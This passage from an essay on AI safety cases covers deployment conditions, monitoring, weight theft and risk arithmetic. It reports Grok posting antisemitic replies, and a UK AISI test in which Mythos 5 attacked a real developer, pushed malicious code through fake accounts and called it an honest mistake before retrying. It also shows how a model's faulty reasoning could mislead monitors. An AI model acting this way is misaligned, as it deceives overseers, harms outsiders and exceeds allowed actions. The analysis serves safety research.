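The second failure began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot had introduced deprecated instructions, so this time nobody had to evade a review of the prompt. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Staff noticed the next morning, and the update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot. Staff then tested the instructions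 to find which lines were responsible. One told Grok to reflect a post's tone in its reply, and under that instruction it echoed extremist posts that it should have refused to go along with.

Grok had a prompt on both occasions, so the first of the three claims was true, but the second was false. The third is more complicated, because in July Grok caused harm by following the stray lines and, as xAI put it, ignoring its core values in certain circumstances. A model's ability to follow instructions therefore supports a safety claim only if the developer can also show which instructions the model receives.

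The published prompts were poor evidence for that. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he suggests that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, rather than manually as it did then. For a safety case, the developer could go further and record the complete text that reaches the model on a sample of live requests, including anything other software added, and compare it with the tested text. This check could have caught both changes within minutes. Checking only the file where engineers keep the prompt might well have missed the one in July.

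Developers also change prompts for good reasons. About a week after the July failure, xAI adjusted Grok's prompts again. Its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and picked up a viral meme about its earlier behaviour. After every such fix, the existing test results are ones obtained with an old prompt. Rerunning every test each time would be slow, and a developer could reasonably run a shorter set after small edits. But it is hard to decide which edits are small, since the line about reflecting a post's tone probably looked harmless to whoever wrote it.

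A model's compliance with instructions is also a matter of degree. xAI instructed Grok 4 to be honest and measured the effect with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to say something it does not believe. The instruction reduced dishonesty, but xAI's model card still reports a dishonesty rate of 43% for the API version. The premise should therefore be a measured rate under a named prompt, because it would be false to say that the model simply follows its instructions.

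xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a different approach to refusals, in which the company trains the model to reason about the refusal policy and then reinforces correct responses. Trained behaviour is harder for one employee to change overnight, but it is also slower to correct, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can still change it.

### Monitoring: coverage, detection, delay and response

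"We monitor for misuse" could be true of a company that reads one conversation in a thousand and reviews the results every quarter. A more precise version, with invented figures, would be: "Our monitors examine every conversation in these products. They flag at least 90% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A member of staff reads each flag within a day, and can stop the activity within an hour of reading it." These sentences cover coverage, detection, delay and response. If the argument is that the developer will stop an attack in progress, it needs them all, and it needs the whole sequence to be faster than the attacker:

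$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to a newly found jailbreak in one to ten days. It assumes that an attacker needs dozens of exchanges with the model over weeks or months. If the attacker needs four weeks and the adjustment takes ten days, Anthropic has 18 days to notice the attack. If the attacker needs only two days, a ten-day response is too late even if Anthropic notices at once. Anthropic concedes that it can't be confident about how likely such short attacks are, and that its assurance is weaker against them. So the monitoring premise depends on an assumption about attackers that improving the monitors can't support.

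In Anthropic's trial, building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but putting it into the live service could take days, so the slow part of the response may not be technical. Retraining on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks in the test data from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic also promises that if it learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, a senior officer will investigate and act within 30 days. That limit is sensible for a review, but the shorter attacks in the company's own threat model take about as long, so an attacker could finish before the deadline.

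Monitoring coverage differs between customers because some use Claude with no data retention. Anthropic has announced a system for monitoring these customers automatically (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). But without stored conversations, staff presumably can't search past use after learning of a new kind of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum considers such retrospective reviews valuable because they can reveal patterns that real-time systems missed.

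In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI cites its observation of Grok's public conversations on X as a way to spot risks and respond rapidly. Anyone on X can see those conversations too, which helps explain why the May fault came to light within hours. The public can't see requests made through a developer interface, so the time taken to detect a fault on X would be poor evidence of how quickly one would be detected in those requests.

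The best detector and the fastest one may also be different programs. Anthropic's real-time classifiers can block a response, but they have to work quickly and cheaply. Its offline monitors, which examine conversations afterwards, perform better but can't intervene right away. A safety case that combines the offline monitors' detection rate with the real-time classifiers' response time claims a performance that neither achieves alone.

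Records help only if someone reads them. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed break-ins by OpenAI's models. The review found three incidents, including one in which a model had scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic already had this evidence, but it was OpenAI's disclosure that prompted the review.

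If a monitor raises no alerts, it may have stopped working or there may have been no misuse to detect, so developers need test cases with known answers. Anthropic planned to run its monitors on participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for reporting jailbreaks, to see whether the monitors identified those who got past the defences. Such a test provides good evidence about detection, because the company knows that there are misuse attempts to find. It provides less evidence about delays in responding unless someone also times the response.

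When a classifier fails completely, the effect on safety depends on how the service is designed. If the model keeps answering harmful requests while the output classifiers are down, Anthropic considers this somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole subject, is available. If the service returns an error instead, the outage delays customers but does not remove the protection.

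### Why weight theft removes most of the other conditions

The premise about weights is that nobody except the developer and its approved hosting partners has a copy, but the evidence usually supports a narrower claim. Anthropic, for example, aimed to be highly protected against most attackers but left nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope. Among more than 100 new security measures, it required any employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person.

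Another measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low limit makes them slow to copy. In a hypothetical example, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, the copy would take more than eleven days, giving the security team that long to notice the traffic. In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary, and rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult were still a goal.

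Anthropic's policy leaves out the most capable state programmes because the company expects tests to show that the model adds little to the harm they can already do. This reasoning works if such a programme steals the model and keeps it, but not if it passes the model on to somebody less capable. Anthropic does consider an attacker who makes a stolen model widely available, but calls this unlikely, partly because it would expect to find out and get the model shut down. That may be true of a public website offering the model, but it is much less convincing for copies that people share privately.

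Clymer and colleagues made secure weights a prerequisite for control arguments because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its monitors. The other premises fail too, because the developer can't vet the thief's account, check fine-tuning, set the system prompt or withdraw the stolen copy.

Theft also spoils a common way of adding up safeguards. Suppose a developer has three, and each fails to stop an attack one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. Now add a 1% chance that the attacker has the weights:

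$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

The attack now gets through about eleven times as often, and improving any of the three safeguards hardly changes the total. The numbers are again made up, but the point holds whenever one event can defeat several safeguards together. Drawing weight security as a fourth safeguard beside the other three hides this. In a diagram, weight security belongs underneath them, as a condition each one needs.

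The developer may never notice that its model weights have been stolen, because use of a stolen copy, unlike misuse of the official service, leaves no traces on the developer's servers. To find out, the developer has to detect the theft or hear about the copy from someone else.

### One model, several envelopes

Because these conditions vary between products, one model usually has several deployment envelopes. xAI sold Grok 4 both as a consumer product and through a developer interface. Consumers could not write their own system prompts, so xAI did not test the consumer version against jailbreaks placed there. Developers could, and in their version Grok answered about 1% of harmful requests under such attacks. Leaving out the consumer test was reasonable, but it depended on a deployment condition, and if xAI had later let consumers write system prompts, it would have had no result for that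 setting. The xAI card also gives figures for deception, political bias and harmful multi-step tasks for the developer version only. Even with safeguards removed, the two versions scored differently on a test of practical virology (60% for the developer version and 71% for the consumer version).

A dispute before the 2026 US midterm elections shows how hard it can be to tell which envelope a test belongs to. Researchers working for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that about 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as were about a third of Claude's. When asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

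An Anthropic spokesperson replied that IFPG had run part of the research through the developer interface, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG told NPR that a separate internal study had found Claude's answers through that interface comparable to those on the website.

Both could be right. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) describe two of Anthropic's election measures in *AI Election Policy*. Claude shows a banner directing users to TurboVote, a voting-information service, and searches the web when a question needs current information. The banner is part of the website, so software that calls the developer interface probably wouldn't display it. The banner also wouldn't change the wording of Claude's answer, so a comparison of answers could easily miss it. Search should improve answers about deadlines. If the website's answers were no better, search may have run on both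 the website and the developer interface, or on neither, or it may not have helped.

Anthropic fairly questions whether the results carry over to the website. IFPG's comparison suggests that they do, though an internal study can't settle the matter. Anthropic's reply also implies that someone who builds a voting-advice app on the developer interface may be offering Claude without safeguards that Anthropic considers important, and the app's users have no way of knowing.

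AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) covered a test of five models through developer interfaces, and noted that this is not exactly how people use chatbots. Wrong polling information is far less severe than the mass-casualty harms that most frontier safety cases address, but a test of weapons-related refusals can also mislead if it accesses the model differently from how users do.

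Anthropic has committed to keeping an inventory of its models across products, testing whether safeguards perform consistently, and reviewing its assumptions before it deploys a model on a new kind of product. The author of a safety case can build on such an inventory by giving each product its own deployment envelope and recording which channel produced each test result. If the author uses one result for two products, the safety case needs separate evidence that they behave alike, such as a comparison of their responses to the same sample of requests.

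| Condition | Useful evidence | Who can make it false | How a failure comes to light | What fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Vetting and key records; tests of fine-tuned models; attempts to reach blocked tools | The developer's staff, vendors, customers who lose a key | Odd usage, a leaked key or a press report, perhaps days later | Test results from the restricted version, for whoever got around the restriction |
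| System prompt | Live text compared with tested text; behaviour measured under that text | Anyone who can edit the prompt or the code that assembles it | Within minutes by automatic comparison, or hours if users have to notice | Results measured under the tested prompt |
| Monitoring | Coverage by product; known test cases; timed responses | Engineers, hosting partners, customers whose terms limit data retention | Possibly never without known test cases | The claim that the developer stops misuse in time |
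| Weight security | Access logs, simulated break-ins, limits on outgoing data | Intruders, insiders, or the developer by publishing the weights | Possibly never | Access limits, system prompt, monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model |

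## What the claim still guarantees when a deployment condition fails

A safety case that relies on a deployment condition A has two premises: "if A is true, the risk is acceptable" and "A is true". Together they imply that the risk is acceptable. For example, A might be the condition that every response passes through the output classifier. Months of testing may support the first premise, while the only support for the second is a routing diagram.

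If some responses turn out to bypass the classifier, the conditional premise is still true, but the developer can no longer use it to conclude that the risk is acceptable. The risk may still be acceptable, perhaps because the model refuses the dangerous requests without the classifier's help, or because nobody who wanted a weapon ever found the unscreened route. Concluding from the failure of A that the system must be dangerous is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

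At first, losing a premise has much the same practical effect as finding that the risk is too high. Under the burden of proof that Buhl and colleagues propose, the developer must again show that the system is safe. But if tests have shown that the risk is too high, the developer has to change the system, whereas if the argument has only lost a premise, the developer may be able to restore the condition or find other evidence for the same conclusion.

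### A false assumption, or a use outside the scope

Suppose a developer's safety case covers a product that can run code, and assumes that the product has no internet connection. An engineer then connects it by mistake, and the model attacks a stranger's server. The safety case covered this product, but one of its premises was false. If instead the developer had claimed safety only for offline use, and a customer who knew this connected the model anyway, the claim would still be true after the same attack. But it wouldn't cover online use, so it would offer the stranger no protection, and the customer couldn't use it as an excuse.

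Two sets of incidents in 2026 show the contrast. In the misconfigured cybersecurity tests, where Anthropic counted four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anyone who judged those tests safe because the environment was sealed relied on a false assumption. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that test too. But Anthropic points out that the testers had connected the model on purpose. A safety argument about a product with classifiers on and no internet connection would not have covered that test.

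The same event can fall outside the scope of one safety argument and violate an assumption of another. UK AISI's test of a powerful model was itself a deployment, so AISI needed a reason to think the test was safe. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI's own safety argument, which it may never have written out, therefore relied on a false premise about the model's behaviour.

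A developer could abuse this distinction by declaring every embarrassing failure out of scope afterwards. It helps to check that the safety case stated the limit before the failure and that the people who had to respect the limit knew about it. Even then, a scope that many customers routinely exceed is a poor basis for a release decision, because the decision-maker is approving what customers will actually do with the model.

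### Adding the failure to the risk estimate

"The risk is below 0.1% if A holds" is a conditional claim. To claim that the risk is below 0.1%, with no "if", a developer has to count what happens when A fails:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Here *P*(harm | *A*) is the probability of harm when the condition holds, and *P*(harm | not *A*) is the probability when it doesn't. For a threshold, take the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. The other numbers are invented. Say the risk inside the envelope is 0.02%, comfortably below the threshold, and the condition has a 1% chance of failing. If *r* is the risk once it has failed, the developer needs:

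$$0.0002 \times 0.99 + r \times 0.01 < 0.001$$

This holds only if *r* is below about 8%. That limit is generous, at 400 times the risk inside the envelope, but the developer has to know that *r* is below it, and test results from inside the envelope can't establish that. Even reducing the risk inside the envelope to zero would raise the limit on *r* only to 10%.

The limit is much more sensitive to the chance that the condition fails:

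| Chance that the condition fails | Highest tolerable risk once it has failed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

If failure makes harm certain, as it might when criminals able and willing to cause that harm steal the weights, the chance of failure has to stay below about 0.08%.

These probabilities must all cover the same period. A condition with a 1% chance of failing each month has an 11% chance of failing at some point in a year, which lowers the tolerable risk after failure from 8% to about 0.7%. A real envelope also contains several conditions, and if there are ten, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%. A careful author would split the "not A" term into separate failures, since losing a system prompt and losing the weights carry very different risks.

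Even if A is true, the 0.02% could be wrong because the tests behind it were bad. Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and past predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, so the forecaster has 95% confidence in the prediction. That confidence describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability. In a safety case, the chance that a response skips the classifier belongs in the forecast, while doubt about whether the testers measured the classifier properly belongs in the confidence.

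Barrett and colleagues also pass on Bloomfield and Rushby's advice that if a safety case is meant to establish a probability, its author should make that probability part of the argument and justify it there. For deployment conditions, this means *P*(not *A*) needs its own claim and evidence. A developer who reports only the conditional figure has made a weaker claim that is easier to support. This is fine as long as whoever approves the release knows that the rest of the sum is missing.

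Evidence about how often a condition fails has to come from records of the running service. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence about how often the failure led to something bad, but to estimate *P*(not *A*), Anthropic would also have to count the runs in which the environment was open to the internet by mistake and the model did nothing remarkable with the access.

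### Layers that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the next one. In an invented example, a classifier and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks, or one in 10,000, get past both. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, about 0.5% of attacks get past the pair, roughly 50 times as many. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would leave the rate at about 0.5%.

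Weight theft is the extreme case of a shared cause, but an ordinary management decision can also be one. AISI both switched off the classifiers and allowed internet access to find out the most that a capable attacker could get from the models. Multiplying separate estimates of the chance of each change would have badly underestimated the chance of both. The runs in AISI's test weren't independent of each other either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

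The model's reasoning can also be a shared cause. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer while describing its targets as simulated "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on the incident, found that the model often reached such conclusions by invalid steps. For example, it inferred that an AI was playing the maintainer because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. The bad inference removes the model's own restraint, and it would also give an innocent explanation to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to decide whether an action is acceptable.

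Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own earlier incidents for this reason. It was more confident about the AISI incident. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports the company saying that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Both could be true, since the incidents are different and Anthropic has more than one monitor. But a safety case shouldn't multiply the failure rate of the model's restraint by the failure rate of a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, unless the monitor has at least been tested on reasoning of this kind. A check that ignores the reasoning is a better complement to the model's restraint. The alert that ended AISI's test came from network monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic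 comes from.

### What can remain of the claim

How much a developer can still claim after a failure depends on what else is in the argument.

Sometimes the claim guarantees nothing once a deployment condition fails. If someone steals the weights of a model whose safety argument depends entirely on classifiers, account checks and monitoring, the developer can make no safety claim about the stolen copy.

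In other cases the developer can fall back on a weaker claim. For example, Anthropic's inability claim about new weapons would still hold if its classifiers failed, but its case on known weapons would not. The evidence for the weaker claim has to come from tests run without the failed safeguard. Tests run with refusals switched on may understate the model's ability, because the model may refuse tasks it could do.

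A third possibility is a guarantee with a time limit. If an attacker needs four weeks of conversations with the model and engineers restore a broken classifier in two days, a single outage may do no harm. (The next section follows a simulated collapse of safeguards through such a period.) The time limit runs from the failure itself, and the developer may not know when that happened. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so the people affected were exposed for about three days.

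Finally, the failure may not affect the claim. Suppose a case lists a safety prompt among its conditions, but the testers ran every chemical weapons test without that prompt. If the prompt is later removed, those results still apply to the service. The chemical weapons claim never needed the condition, though other claims, such as those about political manipulation, might.

An author can work out what the claim still guarantees by removing each condition in turn and writing down the strongest claim that the remaining evidence supports, then doing the same for groups of conditions that could fail together. This is best done before release, because pressure to restore a product for waiting customers after a failure is likely to make people accept a weak fallback claim.

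### AISI's test of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off

Tests with the safeguards switched off give a developer some information about the "not A" term, because they measure what the model does without classifiers to stop it. AISI's test is an unusually well-documented example, partly because it went wrong.

The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and two simulated networks. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 incidents occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic deploys with its general-release models were off.

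XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When they failed, it concluded that the target got its software from GitHub and chose a project there whose developer had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an honest mistake, appeared to fix it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. It stopped only when the run reached its token limit.

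Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. This is only partly reassuring, because AISI attributes the outcome in several cases to human vigilance, with a narrow margin between failure and success. The vigilant people included a volunteer reviewer and a member of the public who opened the suspicious code in a secure environment, neither of whom AISI controlled.

The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) measures unsanctioned actions, none of which caused known harm, so it shouldn't be used as *P*(harm | not *A*) in the formula. The task was also very hard, and AISI sometimes made it harder by mistake, with instructions that put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs in which it got those instructions. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, though, because agents also misbehaved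 in some runs with correct instructions. Finally, the rate is per run, whereas the formula needs the risk over the whole deployment. A one-in-10,000 chance of harm per run becomes a 63% chance over 10,000 independent runs.

In the October follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues tested what the behaviour depends on. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.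 With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

They also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described its tool results as fake. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also replayed the incident itself from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

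What this implies about normal use depends on which product is meant. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5, the general release, has safeguards that Anthropic lifts in Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. UK AISI has said that its test conditions don't reflect how developers make frontier models available to the public.

AISI's test took place outside Fable 5's deployment envelope, and it can't show how often the classifiers would have stopped such an attack, because they were off in every run. It does show that a developer shouldn't rely on the model's restraint as a strong second safeguard. In a safety case, a developer might assign the classifiers and the model's restraint a 1% failure rate each, for a joint rate of 0.01%. But if restraint fails 60% of the time on tasks like AISI's, the joint rate on those tasks is 0.6%, even if the two failures are independent.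 The model might attack more often where there are fewer practical obstacles, because when Mythos 5 held back, the main reasons it gave in its reasoning were obstacles such as failing to create an account.

A trusted partner may well run Mythos 5 itself on long cybersecurity tasks without classifiers. If the partner's network is open to the internet, much of AISI's test set-up falls within the deployment conditions the safety case covers. The partner may have better network controls and closer supervision than AISI had, but then the safety of the deployment depends on those controls, and someone should be checking them.

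The results don't settle how the models behave in other kinds of work. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they have no evidence beyond cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic, in the statement that The Indian Express quotes, considers the underlying failures not necessarily specific to such incidents. Nor do the low rates for newer models settle whether the problem is fixed. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, a possibility that appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of samples and much more often in that of later Claude models. If so, the 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 describes a setting that ordinary users don't share. (A later section deals with conditions that the model itself can make false.)

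In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI concludes that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Its argument for running a test will then depend on network controls and live monitoring, which engineers can inspect, instead of a guess about what the agent will do.

### Whether a claim about a controlled setting is worth having

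These results also support a more general objection to claims with a limited scope. Sixteen factual clarifications left Mythos 5's attack rate at 100%, and one more section of text cut it to 12%. Grok's failures and the research on fine-tuning support the same objection. If behaviour changes this easily, then evidence that a model is safe in one set-up under the developer's control is very weak evidence that it is safe in any other, and a critic could fairly ask why a regulator should care about the claim at all.

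The usual reply is that every engineering safety case has a scope. Buhl and colleagues list scope as one of the four components of any safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. It is useful to know that a car is safe on roads, even if it isn't safe at every speed on every surface. A developer that runs a model on its own servers also has more control over the conditions of use than a car maker does. For example, the developer can refuse to sell fine-tuning or can lock the system prompt, whereas a car maker can't stop an owner from driving off-road.

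A car with its load slightly off centre is only slightly less stable, and the driver can usually feel it, whereas a language model can go from acceptable to dangerous because of one line that nobody thought important, with no outward sign until it acts. Such fragile behaviour means a high *P*(harm | not *A*), and the developer can only compensate by making *P*(not *A*) very small. The claim is then about as strong as the evidence that the model stays within the assumed deployment conditions.

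Clymer and colleagues have the developer justify claims about the deployment setting before analysing how the AI systems behave in it. Their examples include the claims that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. The second is much harder to support because it is a prediction about other people's conduct. A developer who can't support it could stop offering fine-tuning, which would remove the need for the premise.

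Assuring the envelope doesn't answer the whole objection, because much of the text that affects a model's behaviour comes from inside the envelope. The developer can fix the system prompt, but users write their own messages, and a claim that excluded unusual messages would exclude much of the public. In long tasks, some of the text doesn't come from people. The original summary in AISI's incident used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which no access rule or locked prompt would have prevented. Järviniemi and colleagues had to correct the wording before starting their experiments.

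For variation of this kind, the developer has to show that the risk stays acceptable across everything the envelope allows. This requires tests that vary the wording, the length of the task and the information available to the model, much as AISI did with its clarifications, and safeguards that still work when the model's behaviour shifts. Testing slightly outside the envelope also makes sense. If the risk rises slowly there, a brief lapse in some condition is probably tolerable, but if it rises sharply, the developer needs much stronger evidence that the condition will hold. A developer who publishes the weights can't enforce an envelope, so only a claim that holds wherever people run the model would be reassuring.

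## A worked case: the premise that misuse safeguards stay in place

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, argue separately that a model is safe while its safeguards stay in place and that they will stay in place. In their hypothetical case, a developer offers an AI assistant through an interface. They leave the type of harm open, although a few passages mention pathogens. AISI, where several of the team work, presents the case as one way among others to make such an argument in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

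Without safeguards, this assistant could give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't use an inability argument and needs a control argument instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also calls for a control argument once a model has dangerous capabilities.

The case is about "novices", individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice makes a "misuse attempt" by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route.

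### The four main claims

- **C0:** The assistant does not increase risk in a class of harms X above a set threshold.
- **C1:** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one pathway, Y.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedural policies, the assistant will not raise risk through pathway Y above the threshold.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place for the duration of the deployment, or the developer will improve them.

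The threshold is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths per year. C2 is a conditional claim, and C3 is its condition. A reviewer who doubts C3 can therefore reject C0 without disputing any test results.

C3 supplies only half of the condition, because C2 also requires the developer to follow its policies. Under its three policies, the developer releases the assistant only if evaluations put the risk below the threshold, keeps testing the safeguards throughout the deployment, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. C2 includes a claim, C2.1, that the developer will make corrections within the month, but the only evidence for it is the policies themselves, which show what the company intends to do. Records of practice runs would be better evidence, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers hold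 such drills before release.

C2.1 also has two wordings. In the outline, the month starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it starts when the developer identifies risk above it. Only the first wording supports C0, because under the second the assistant could exceed the threshold for a month while the developer kept its promise.

### Seventeen items of evidence for C2 and two for C3

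Clymer and colleagues list seventeen items of evidence under C2. Five concern the red team, the people who try to get past the safeguards in testing. The developer hires them for their technical record, pays them large sums for success, makes sure they own no shares in the company, and gives them at least the resources and information a novice would have. It also keeps their requests out of the safeguards' training data, except through routine patching in live use. Several of the other items consist only of the words "expert assessment". The evidence for C2 is therefore uneven, but a reviewer can see what the experts were supposed to assess.

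C3 has two items. The first refers back to the three policies, none of which requires anyone to check that the safeguards are running for every user. The second is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards, which doesn't cover the developer's own staff or its mistakes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a mistake of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received an alert.

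Anthropic later had a model search every message sent on those platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that other such gaps exist. It had overlooked the contractor platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026, and has since changed that report's assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

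If the invented developer had such a gap, both items of evidence for C3 could still be true. No outsider would have removed anything, and the company could be following all three policies. Its red team would be testing the public product, where the classifiers worked. The seventeen items under C2 wouldn't reveal the gap either, since they describe how well the safeguards work when they are on.

An author could support C3 much better by comparing the number of responses with the number of classifier verdicts on every route to the model, and by limiting who can switch safeguards off. Anthropic has said it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

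C3 is also a stronger commitment than a real developer might make. In 2025 Anthropic reserved the right to change its safeguards, or to turn them off if it found that a model did not need them. That is reasonable, since a safeguard may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. To allow for such changes, a safety case would have to replace "the safeguards will stay in place" with a rule about who can remove a safeguard and on what evidence.

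### Measuring the effort of getting past the safeguards

The invented developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and screens inputs and outputs with classifiers. It checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks. The safeguard evaluation measures how much time all this costs an attacker:

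1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice on pathway Y would need.
2. Red-team members try to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Each response gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.
3. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evading the safeguards.
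4. The developer adds time for account bans. Actual bans would waste the red team's time, so members only learn when they would have lost an account and take a time penalty. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

This can be compared with some real measurements. UKTN (2025) reports that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on GPT-5.5, released in 2026. OpenAI then updated its safeguards.

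These times leave out bans and patching, so they cover only part of the effort counted in the safety case. But once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, each further request takes little extra time until the developer patches it, and six hours is a minor obstacle to someone prepared to spend weeks. Novices would presumably need longer than experts, but the safety case deliberately uses a red team more skilled than novices to be cautious, so it can't also include the extra time novices would need. With a result like this, most of the protection would have to come from bans and fast patching.

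### From effort to risk

The "uplift model" converts the time cost into an estimate of harm. It compares three situations: no assistant ($A_{\text{none}}$), an assistant without safeguards ($A_{\text{pre}}$), and an assistant with them ($A_{\text{post}}$). The symbols are:

- $a$, the expected number of misuse attempts in a year
- $D$, the expected damage from each successful attempt
- $T$, the time a novice is willing to invest, which varies between people and has probability density $f_T(t)$
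- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$, the probability that an attempt succeeds after time $t$ in each situation
- $Q$, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards
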